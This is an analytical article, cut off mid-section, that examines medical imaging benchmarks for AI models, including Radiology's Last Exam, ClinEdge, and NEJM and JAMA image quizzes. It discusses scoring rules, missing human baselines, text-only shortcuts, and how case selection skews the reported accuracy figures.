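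Gemini's improvement over earlier models doesn't depend on the trainees. Through a website, the best score rose from 30% (GPT-5) to 51% (Gemini). Through the API, it rose from 26% (GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting) to 57% (Gemini). Gemini correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for an intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Appendicitis is a common emergency, so rarity does not explain all of GPT-5's errors.

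### RadLE 2.0

In 2026 the group released a second version with 200 cases. Models and radiologists could now answer "I don't know" and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

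These totals are 49% and 38% of the maximum, but they are not accuracies. As Datta explained to ReachMD, a correct answer earns points equal to the stated confidence and a wrong answer loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero. (Four points for each of 200 cases would come to only 800, so the published index must use a different scale, perhaps ten points per case.)

Suppose a fully confident answer gains ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Two readers answer with full confidence whenever they answer, and each gets 120 of the 200 cases right. The first gets the other 80 wrong and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. The second gets 40 wrong and says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, scoring 1,200 − 400 = 800 points. The second reader's score is twice the first's, although both have an accuracy of 60%.

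This kind of scoring has a side effect. If a reader has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of c, the expected number of points is

cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

For any p above one half, the maximum confidence gives the highest expected score. A reader who is 60% sure expects 0.8 points from a confidence of 4 and 0.4 points from a more honest 2. Saying "I don't know" is best for any p below one half. As Datta describes it, then, the rule rewards a model for recognizing when it is more likely wrong than right, but not for stating exactly how likely it is to be right.

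The models ranked differently on raw accuracy, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro led them and nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the 231-point gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 therefore probably comes from how they handled the cases they could not solve. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

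The results so far compare as follows.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | The same 50 | 200 |
| "I don't know" allowed | No | No | Yes |
| Main score | Accuracy, with half points | Accuracy, with half points | Points weighted by confidence |
| Radiologists | 83% | 83% (not retested) | 988.7 of 2,000 |
| Best model | GPT-5, 30% | Gemini 3 Pro, 51% or 57% | Claude Fable 5, 758 of 2,000 |

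In the table, models go from 53 points behind the radiologists to nearly level in accuracy, but better models account for only the first part of that change. Between August and November 2025, the cases, the prompt and the grading stayed the same, and the best score rose by 21 points through the websites and by 31 through the API.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 26 to 32 points below the radiologists on the first version of the test and almost level with them on the second. Unless Google changed the model substantially under the same name, the gap narrowed mostly because the test changed.

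The new cases could be harder for people or easier for models than the old ones, and the radiologists may have been a different group. The option to answer "I don't know" probably contributed too. It tends to lower the more cautious reader's raw accuracy, because a radiologist who declines to answer a doubtful case cannot get it right, while a model that guesses sometimes will. If the radiologists declined one case in five, their accuracy could not exceed 80%.

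The lab has announced a full paper, which could separate these explanations. It would need to report how often each reader answered "I don't know" and how accurate each was on the cases they did answer. If the new set includes any of the original 50 cases, separate results for those would show how much the other cases changed the outcome.

### Should regulators require tests on hard cases?

Datta and colleagues conclude that regulators should require tests on highly complex cases instead of relying only on results from standard datasets. They also want developers to disclose how their models perform on difficult benchmarks, and human experts to oversee any clinical use. Their reason is that standard datasets consist mostly of common diseases with clear signs, whereas expert judgement matters most and mistakes do the most harm in difficult cases.

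RSNA's *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), a webinar for radiologists, gives a reason not to rely on such tests. Rare, difficult or exam-style cases may reveal a model's limitations and how it fails, but a large set of routine cases may give a better estimate of its clinical performance and its effect on a department's work.

The number of errors supports the RSNA's point. In the example where hard cases are 5% of the work, a model that gets 30% of them right misreads hard cases amounting to 3.5% of all scans. If it is 95% accurate on the rest, it also misreads routine cases amounting to 4.75% of all scans. More than half of its mistakes would then be on routine scans, which RadLE leaves out by design. An error on a hard case may well do more harm on average, as Datta and colleagues believe, but their study does not measure harm, and a missed appendicitis can be as dangerous as a missed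 rare syndrome.

The case for testing on hard scans is stronger where nobody checks the model's answer. A patient who uploads a scan does not know whether it is difficult, and neither does a family doctor without training in radiology. High average accuracy does little to protect them if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A test on hard cases can expose this problem, and the second version of RadLE does so better than the first, which did not allow models to express doubt. But a model that answered "I don't know" to most routine scans would be safe and nearly useless, and detecting that would require a test on routine scans.

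A regulator could therefore reasonably require a radiologist to check a model's readings if the model does poorly on cases like RadLE's. A good result would not be enough to drop that requirement, because the test does not show how the model handles normal scans, ambiguous ones or ultrasound. Datta similarly told ReachMD that leaderboard results almost never hold up in the real world. He advises hospitals to ask vendors whether they have validated a tool at several outside centres, and to try it locally before signing a large contract.

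## ClinEdge: thirty-two patient cases chosen to mislead models

ClinEdge, released in October 2026, is a set of 32 patient cases, mostly orthopaedic. A surgeon chose cases with some feature likely to mislead a model, and seven AI systems each passed between 15.6% and 25.0% of them. No doctors have taken the same test, so the low scores could mean that the systems are bad at such cases or that most doctors would fail them too.

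### The cases and the results

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, drew the cases from one clinical team's practice and referral networks. Each case had to contain at least one feature that the team expected to defeat pattern matching:

- a hidden finding that is easy and dangerous to miss
- an implant whose identity decides the treatment
- a condition that needs a separate grade on each side of the body
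- a history that conflicts with the image
- anatomy that rules out the usual operation
- a patient whom doctors should leave alone

Thirty of the cases include X-rays, CT scans or MRI scans, one includes a photograph, and one is text only. The correct answer is what happened to the patient, including what surgeons found and which treatment worked. In one published case, the systems had to diagnose a 25-year-old who had been in a road accident two days earlier. The X-ray shows fractures in the thigh bone and the kneecap, and only two systems found both.

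The researchers used each system's public app at its highest reasoning setting and asked about each case once. A free-response answer passed if acting on it would have been acceptable care. A multiple-choice answer had to include the right option and sound reasoning to pass.

| System | Cases passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 8 | 25.0% | 13–42% |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 | 25.0% | 13–42% |
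| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 | 21.9% | 11–39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 21.9% | 11–39% |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 7 | 21.9% | 11–39% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 | 15.6% | 7–32% |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 | 15.6% | 7–32% |

There were 11 cases that all seven systems failed and one that all seven passed. The ranking means little, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because even the gap between first and last could easily be due to chance. Four of Perplexity's failures were technical, such as an X-ray that would not upload. It passed 25% of the 28 cases it completed, the same rate as the leaders.

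Together the systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21.0%, with a reported interval of 16.2% to 26.8%. That interval treats the attempts as independent, but verdicts on the same case tend to be the same. Accounting for this widens the interval to roughly 14% to 30%. Six scenarios appear twice, once in each question format, so the 32 cases cover only 26 different scenarios.

One of the two leaders may not have seen the images directly. LiteLLM's *Sarvam.ai*, a page of developer documentation, lists text as the only input for Sarvam 105B, and Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* mentions multimodal models only as future work. However, the model powers the Indus app, and Business Today (2026) reports that users can upload images there for analysis, so another component may pass image information to the model. If Sarvam got little from the scans, its 25% would be close to what a model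 would score without images, and the best of the other systems would have gained nothing from seeing them. Sharma and colleagues could have tested this by running the other systems without images, but they did not.

### One surgeon's choices

Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, chose the cases, wrote every scenario and set of answer options, designed the scoring rubric and did the first grading of all 224 answers. Nineteen physicians then checked each case for clinical validity and each grade against the saved conversation. They settled disagreements by discussion and majority view.

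Such a review can catch a wrong answer key, an unfair grade or a case that makes no clinical sense. The paper does not report how many cases the panel rejected or how many grades it changed, so it is hard to tell how much this review caught. The reviewers checked the surgeon's grades, which is a weaker test than grading the answers blind. Sixteen of the nineteen reviewers are orthopaedic surgeons and none is a radiologist. Seventeen trained or work at the same medical college in Jaipur, where Sharma also trained, so they may share habits that surgeons elsewhere would question.

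Reviewing the chosen cases could not correct for the ones that nobody considered. Suppose the team had treated 200 patients with a hidden second fracture, and models would have found it in 150 of them. If the surgeon picked the three most misleading films, the panel could correctly confirm that all three were real, important and properly graded. The models might still fail all three, even though they would have been right on 75% of the full group.

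ClinEdge's admission rule relied on the surgeon's expectations rather than on models' answers, which WorldBench's rule used. But the ClinEdge team saw some models' answers before the final grading. For example, ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis for one published case on an earlier date. Sharma and colleagues do not report whether such early results affected which cases they kept.

### Answer options taken from models' errors

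Eleven of the cases are multiple-choice, with three to five options and one correct answer. Several of the wrong options are "exactly the answers systems volunteered in free-response form". On 9 of the 11 cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, and on 7 of them at least five systems did. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from another company's system is rarely an independent check.

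The systems agreed far more often than they would have by chance. If seven systems guessed at random, a majority would pick the same wrong option on about 35% of questions with three options and 13% of questions with five. Out of eleven questions, this would happen on between one and four.

Some of this agreement comes from how the surgeon wrote the options. Suppose five of the seven systems answer an open question by recommending an operation for a patient who needs rest. If that operation is not among the options, the five have to choose something else and may well choose different options. If the surgeon has seen their answers and adds the operation to the list, all five will probably choose it. The multiple-choice result then mostly repeats an error the surgeon had already seen.

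Tempting wrong options also lower the score. The systems passed 15 of their 77 multiple-choice attempts, or 19.5%, while random guessing would be right 20% to 33% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable because choosing the right option was not enough to pass. In one case, all seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they misread the image.

Better evidence that models share errors comes from questions whose options were not taken from models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on general-knowledge exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. So the concern about second opinions is reasonable, but ClinEdge's options make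 it a poor measure of the problem's size.

The verdicts on all 32 cases suggest a weaker effect than the multiple-choice answers do. On average, two systems got the same verdict 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if systems with the same scores failed independently. So when one system failed a case, a second also failed it about 84% of the time, compared with 79% under independence. Most of the shared failure comes from the low pass rate.

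Models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was scored as wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. ClinEdge's treatment answers are especially open to this problem because a patient's recovery shows that a treatment worked, but not that the alternatives would have failed. This matters less for diagnoses, since a second fracture is either there or not. An outside audit should start with the nine cases on which most systems agreed on an answer that differs from the key.

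### The same case in two formats

Six scenarios appear once as a multiple-choice question and once as a free-response question, with the same patient and images. Seven systems answered both versions of each, which gives 42 pairs of verdicts.

| Scenario | Passed as multiple choice | Passed as free response | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn cervical spine | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 |
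| Failed knee fixation | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with other illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 |
| Deformity in both legs of a child | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 42 verdicts (38%) changed with the format, ten in favour of free response and six in favour of multiple choice. Six of the ten came from the spine scenario, where six systems failed the multiple-choice version but passed the free-response version, the only case in the benchmark that every system passed. The grading notes suggest this is because a system can pass the free-response version by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but has to choose one in the multiple-choice version. On the leg injuries, by contrast, the options seem to have helped some systems towards the right diagnosis.

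Sharma and colleagues call the format effect real because the 95% interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. But some verdicts would change even if a system answered the same version twice, and the team had noticed systems giving different answers on different dates. The share should be compared with that rate of change, not with zero, but a single run per case isn't enough to measure it. Verdicts in one format did little to predict verdicts in the other. If the two sets had been unrelated, about 37% of the pairs would have differed, almost exactly the share that did.

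### The missing human baseline

Sharma and colleagues say a trainee surgeon should be able to handle these cases, but they did not test any trainees. As with WorldBench, it is therefore unclear how much of the difficulty lies in the cases themselves. Some of it may come from having to commit to a plan without examining the patient or asking questions.

The surgeon who selected the cases could not easily judge this, because a missed fracture looks obvious to someone who knows it is there. The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. In one published case, the systems had to give the next step in treating a man who had injured his pelvis five days earlier. Six of the seven failed, and they were repeatedly criticized for not describing which walls and columns of the bone were involved. The question does not ask for that description, and a competent surgeon answering briefly might also leave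 it out.

Radiologists scored 83% on the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, so doctors can do well on cases that other doctors picked for difficulty. That score can't serve as a human baseline for ClinEdge, which mostly asks for treatment plans and has different graders. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, authors without a human baseline should explain why a comparison was inappropriate or infeasible and provide another reference point. Sharma and colleagues plan to add physicians in the next version of ClinEdge but provide no other reference point in this one.

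A surgeon baseline would be most informative for the 11 cases that every system failed. If most surgeons passed them, those cases would be a useful list of things that models cannot yet do. If surgeons failed them too, or gave the same "wrong" answer as the models, the answer key would be the first thing to check.

### From hard cases to overall accuracy

As with Radiology's Last Exam, overall accuracy depends mostly on the routine cases that the benchmark leaves out. Let h be the share of cases like ClinEdge's in a doctor's work and r the accuracy on all the others. Overall accuracy is then

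0.21h + (1 − h)r

| Share of ClinEdge-like cases (h) | Overall, if r is 95% | Overall, if r is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 70% |
| 5% | 91% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% |

If hard cases make up 5% of the total, raising their pass rate from 21% to 100% would add only four points, while moving from the lower value of r to the higher would add almost 24. ClinEdge has no data on r or h, and h must vary a great deal between doctors. A family doctor seldom has to identify an implant from an X-ray, but a surgeon who repairs failed operations may do it every week.

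The same formula also shows that a test like this becomes more important as a system gets better at routine cases, because hard cases then cause a larger share of its remaining errors. They cause most of the errors when 0.79h is greater than (1 − h)(1 − r). That happens once hard cases make up about 6% of the work if r is 95%, or just over 1% if r is 99%.

### Claims about deployment

Sharma and colleagues warn that their failure rates "should never be read as everyday error rates". They also argue in the same discussion that the findings "stack badly" for deployment, because the systems tend towards overtreatment, follow a false patient history over a correct image and fail in the same ways as one another.

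The claim about overtreatment depends heavily on the choice of cases. One criterion for including a case was that holding back is correct but intervening is tempting. On such cases, a model can hardly err by doing too little. To show that models generally lean towards surgery, the set would need a comparable number of patients who need an operation that looks unnecessary, and the paper does not report how many such patients it includes.

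They also suggest that the shared failures come from similar training data. That may be right, but cases that are hard for any model would produce them too. Such broad conclusions are common. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in studies that evaluate language models state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Sharma and colleagues at least state precisely which systems and settings they tested.

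Their observation about confidence holds up better. No system expressed uncertainty, requested a better image or declined to answer on any case it failed. A patient with a difficult scan would have had no warning, however rare such scans are.

The authors disclose that they may offer graded evaluations on ClinEdge as a service to AI developers. They had no outside funding and have no financial ties to the companies they tested. Still, a test that leading models fail is easier to sell than one they pass, and the surgeon who chose the cases is among those offering the service. The team has published four cases and withheld the other 28, so outsiders cannot check most of the answer key, which is also true of ClockBench. Surgeons with no connection to the team could answer the withheld cases under a confidentiality agreement, which would both test the key and provide the human baseline.

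## Medical quiz and examination images: high scores that did not depend on the image

Editors of journal quizzes and examinations choose images to teach or test doctors, whereas ClinEdge's surgeon chose cases to mislead models. Models score much higher on the editors' questions, often without needing the images. In 2025, GPT-5 correctly answered 80.9% of a set of questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), and 67.6% after researchers removed the images. Such scores understate how hard it is to read medical images.

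### What makes quiz questions easier

The NEJM's Image Challenge shows an image and offers five possible answers, one of which is correct. Doctors in a clinic don't have a short list that is certain to include the right diagnosis. Editors also want images that readers can learn from, so they will tend to prefer a classic appearance of a disease to a faint one. The journal publishes the answers online, so models may have seen them in training.

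In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned radiology teaching cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online collection, into five-option questions. They removed 137 cases because the patient's history named or hinted at the diagnosis. Four text-only language models all answered another 1,074 correctly without the images, and four smaller models trained on the task all answered 180 more. The researchers apparently started from 2,996 cases, so models could answer about 42% of them from the text. Luck explains almost none of this, because four models guessing at random would all be right on only one question in 625.

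The answer options also gave clues. The right answer was the longest option in over half of the cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and models were 5 to 10 points more accurate on those cases. Yao and colleagues think the right answer is often the longest because the real diagnosis tends to be worded more specifically for the patient.

Answer options also help when they contain no such clue, since a model only has to recognize the answer. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, gave 27 small models questions about school science diagrams. Average accuracy was 77.6% with options and 40.5% without.

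### Early results on quizzes and examinations

OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023, and researchers soon tried it on medical quizzes. According to the review *Advancing medical imaging with language models*, it got 61% on 936 Image Challenge cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), while human respondents got 49%, and it did especially well when the text was informative. On another NEJM series of longer cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 30% of cases with the images and 32% without them.

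Other examinations gave similar results. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone and that adding the images did not help. On the RSNA's 2023 Case of the Day questions, GPT-4V did better with only the text, according to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4V flops on RSNA 'Case of the Day' questions*.

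Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, looked at the explanations behind GPT-4V's right answers. For 207 Image Challenge questions, they asked the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then graded the model's explanations.

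GPT-4V scored 81.6% and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who could look things up scored 95.2%, although they might have found the published answers online. The physicians found a fault in the model's description of the image in 27.2% of its right answers (46 of 169), but faults in its medical knowledge in only 8.9%.

This does not mean that GPT-4V answered 27.2% of those questions without using the image, because some of the faults were partial. In one case, it correctly identified syphilis but did not realize that two skin lesions had the same cause. When a second physician graded some of the descriptions, agreement was only moderate (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

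Jin and colleagues also found that GPT-4V correctly answered 78% of the questions that the physicians had missed and 83% of the rest. Questions that were hard for specialists were therefore only slightly harder for the model, which is odd for a test of skill. The model would show this pattern if it had seen the published answers, but also if it had a wide knowledge of rare diseases.

In 2025 a newer model caught up with radiologists on the RSNA questions. *One Year On* (Hou, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 95 questions from the 2024 meeting. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 56 right (59%) and two senior radiologists got 55 and 63. GPT-4 got 39, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 34.

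With 95 questions, the 95% interval around o1's score is about ±10 points, so o1 could be somewhat worse or better than either radiologist. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well o1 reads scans, because the questions include written context, which GPT-4V had relied on a year earlier. On Radiology's Last Exam, which gives no patient history or answer options, OpenAI's later model o3 scored 23% and radiologists scored 83%. The cases also differ, so the missing text explains only part of the gap.

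### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft ran the most detailed tests of what these scores depend on, a series of stress tests on six models. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The figures below come from the preprint, and the journal's may differ.

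The first test removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association.

| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
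| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.2% | 32.6% | 33.2% | 25.3% |

GPT-5 scored less than four points higher on JAMA with the image than without it. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues also judged that most JAMA questions could be solved from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore mainly evidence of medical knowledge and skill at reasoning from a written case.

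For the second test, Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, because its response was usually a refusal with a request for the image.

GPT-5 got 66.3% of these 175 questions right with the image. If all 175 are among the 743, it got 85.4% of the other 568 right with the image and 76.8% without it. If the target population is cases that require the image, the full NEJM set overstates GPT-5's accuracy by about 15 points.

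### Changing the options

Gu and colleagues then changed the answer options on the same 175 questions. In one test they shuffled the order, and in another they replaced one to four of the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. The table shows the results for replacing all four.

| Model | Text only | Shuffled | Four replaced | With image | Shuffled | Four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
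| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 92.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 84.0% |

The shuffling results are weak evidence. Shuffling lowered three models' scores by 4.0 to 6.3 points when they had no images, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where answers tend to appear. With images, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points, which they suggest may be random variation. With only 175 questions, both the drops and the gain could be random.

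Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. Without the image, every model that usually answered fell to about chance, so the original set of options must have helped them. A model may have memorized the published question and recognized it from its five options. It may also have learned how editors write questions. If editors choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, the right one is often the option with the most in common with the others. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

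The same table also contains the best evidence that the models do use the images. With four unrelated options, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it, a gain of 71 points that it could only have made by using the image. However, ruling out four unrelated diseases is much easier than distinguishing similar ones.

Another variant replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Gu and colleagues say this raised scores for all models, although without images o3 dropped from 37.7% to 34.3%. GPT-5 rose to 42.9%. They interpret the increase as a sign that models treat "Unknown" as a weak option rather than as a way to abstain. GPT-5's score is consistent with this, since it would score about 45% if it never chose "Unknown" and spread the answers it had given to the replaced option over the remaining options in the same proportions as before.

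### Swapping the image

In the fifth test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's score rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the models rely, in a brittle way, on learned pairs of images and answers. In one of their examples, four of five models still answered dermatomyositis (a disease of skin and muscle) when the new image showed porphyria. But a model that ignored the image would have kept the old answer every time and scored close to zero, so the models must often have used the new image.

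Some of the drop probably comes from the new images, which Gu and colleagues found through Google's image search. The NEJM's editors had picked the originals as good examples of their diseases, and the replacements may have been less typical. The researchers acknowledge that the swap may have changed the difficulty. Counting how often the models wrongly gave the original answer would help show which explanation matters more.

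In the last test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on about 100 NEJM and radiology questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers also found correct answers with explanations that described features absent from the image, much as Jin and colleagues had found with GPT-4V.

Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a robustness score, but two of its parts conflict. Without the image, a model loses points on the first test if its accuracy drops and on the second if its accuracy stays above chance. GPT-4o, which correctly refused to diagnose missing images, does worse than GPT-5 on the first part and better on the second. The separate test results are more useful than the combined score.

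### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in the preprint date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may read images much better, so these results are not a good basis for judging current models. The findings about the questions are less affected, because if GPT-5 can answer a question from its text alone, a later model with more medical knowledge probably can too.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They gave the models the questions without the images and did not tell them anything was missing. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

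These percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model gets 70% of them right with the images, random guessing would still score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy.

By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, at least one newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, is an exception to their claim that models' accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy they gained from them. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, it got 335 of 1,042 right without images (32.1%) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Its gain also exceeded its accuracy without images on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions.

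They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It did this using only patterns in the wording and structure of the questions.

A later result is harder to interpret. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only medical model scored 55.3% on 2,297 chest X-ray questions, 14.1 points below Gemma-4-26B, which used the images. Most of the questions asked whether a finding was present, and the text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of those. Its score therefore depended more on how many of the correct answers were "yes" than on any medical clue.

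### What an image-free baseline shows

*PSF-Med* (2026) ran image-free baselines by replacing each medical image with a plain white square or random noise, rather than using the simplest method, leaving the image out. The two replacements gave results within 2% of each other. The paper also gave models another patient's image and recorded whether the answer changed.

The wording of the request can change the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on most kinds of question. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns that it does not use when told to guess. Many benchmark builders look for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess, so they may miss some.

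GPT-5 scored 13.3 points higher on the NEJM questions with the images than without them, a net gain of 99 of the 743 questions. It therefore got at least 99 questions right with the image that it got wrong without it. The actual number could be higher, because it may also have got some questions wrong only when it had the image.

However, a high score without images does not show that a model ignores images when it has them. A doctor who reads about a smoker coughing up blood may suspect lung cancer before opening the scan, but will still look at it. A low score also does not prove that a question needs the image, because a model can score low by refusing to answer, as GPT-4o did.

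The problem also occurs outside medicine. Joshi and colleagues ran 27 models without images on 33 datasets and built a cleaned collection called DatBench. They discarded 72% of the questions in the general benchmarks as answerable without the image. Some needed only general knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development, and others gave all the necessary information in the text. Models could also answer "What color is the toilet?" because most toilets are white. Removing the images lowered models' scores by 60.2 points on counting but only 13.0 on mathematics.

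The 72% depends on a strict rule. For questions with open answers, Joshi and colleagues usually discarded an item if one or more of the 27 models got it right, so a single lucky guess at a color could remove it. They allowed more correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. Otherwise they would have removed nearly all of these questions, since at least one of 27 random guessers will almost always pick the right option out of four. Their models were also all small (1 to 10 billion parameters), and larger ones could probably answer more questions without the image.

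### Deleting the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues used a method called B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models under comparison answers it correctly without the image. They applied it to three benchmarks, comparing GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
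| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The method removes many sound questions. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, even if the text gave no clue. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM both have five options, so many of the questions B-Clean removed from them could have been answered correctly by luck.

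The cleaning also filters against models, as WorldBench's annotators did, but it uses the answers models give without the image. When the text suggests an answer, the filter tends to remove the question if that answer is right and keep it if that answer is wrong. It also keeps questions with a wrong answer key more often than those with a correct one. On MicroVQA, the three models average 20.2% after cleaning, almost exactly chance, although they got about two thirds of the full set right. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are not absolute measures and are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

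Removing cases that can be diagnosed from the history alone can create a bias in the opposite direction, making a benchmark underestimate a model's accuracy in clinical work. Suppose the history points to the right diagnosis for 70% of a clinic's patients. A model that gets both the history and the scan is right about 90% of those patients and 50% of the others, so its accuracy in the clinic is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. If the benchmark leaves out the first group, the model scores 50%. That figure is right for patients whose history does not help, but it is 28 points too low for the clinic.

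Yao and colleagues used a gentler rule for their Eurorad questions. They dropped a case only if all four text-only models answered it correctly, so lucky guesses removed very few cases. But when a case had more than five options, they kept the wrong ones that o4-mini had chosen most often, which makes the questions harder for models, as ClinEdge's answer options did. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 57.2% on the final 720 cases. That score could understate how well it would do on the original teaching cases, even with the leaked diagnoses removed.

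A patient's age, symptoms and blood tests are legitimate evidence, but whether to keep them in a test question depends on where the text came from. Someone writing a quiz question already knows the diagnosis and can choose details that point to it, while a doctor writing a referral note is still looking for the diagnosis. A fairer test of clinical use would keep the history as the doctor wrote it before the diagnosis and report the model's scores with and without the image.

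Testing physicians on the text alone would also help show what kind of clues the text contains. If they got about two thirds of the NEJM questions right without the images, as GPT-5 did, the clues would mostly be ordinary medical evidence. Physicians without the images should score close to 20% on the 175 questions that clinicians judged to need them. If they did, GPT-5's 37.7% on those questions would more likely come from memorized questions or from patterns in how editors write the options.

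## Skin cancer diagnosis in clinic patients: testing on cases as they arrive

Researchers can avoid choosing cases themselves by testing a model on every patient who visits a clinic during a set period, or on a random sample of those patients. The cases in a JAMA Dermatology study, which news outlets described in 2026 as a real-world test of AI on skin cancer, came from an online test for doctors, and the researchers had deliberately included difficult ones. Hospital records from Yale and the University of Michigan are closer to the cases that arrive at a clinic. General-purpose models did worse on Yale's patients than on public collections of skin photographs.

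### The JAMA Dermatology study

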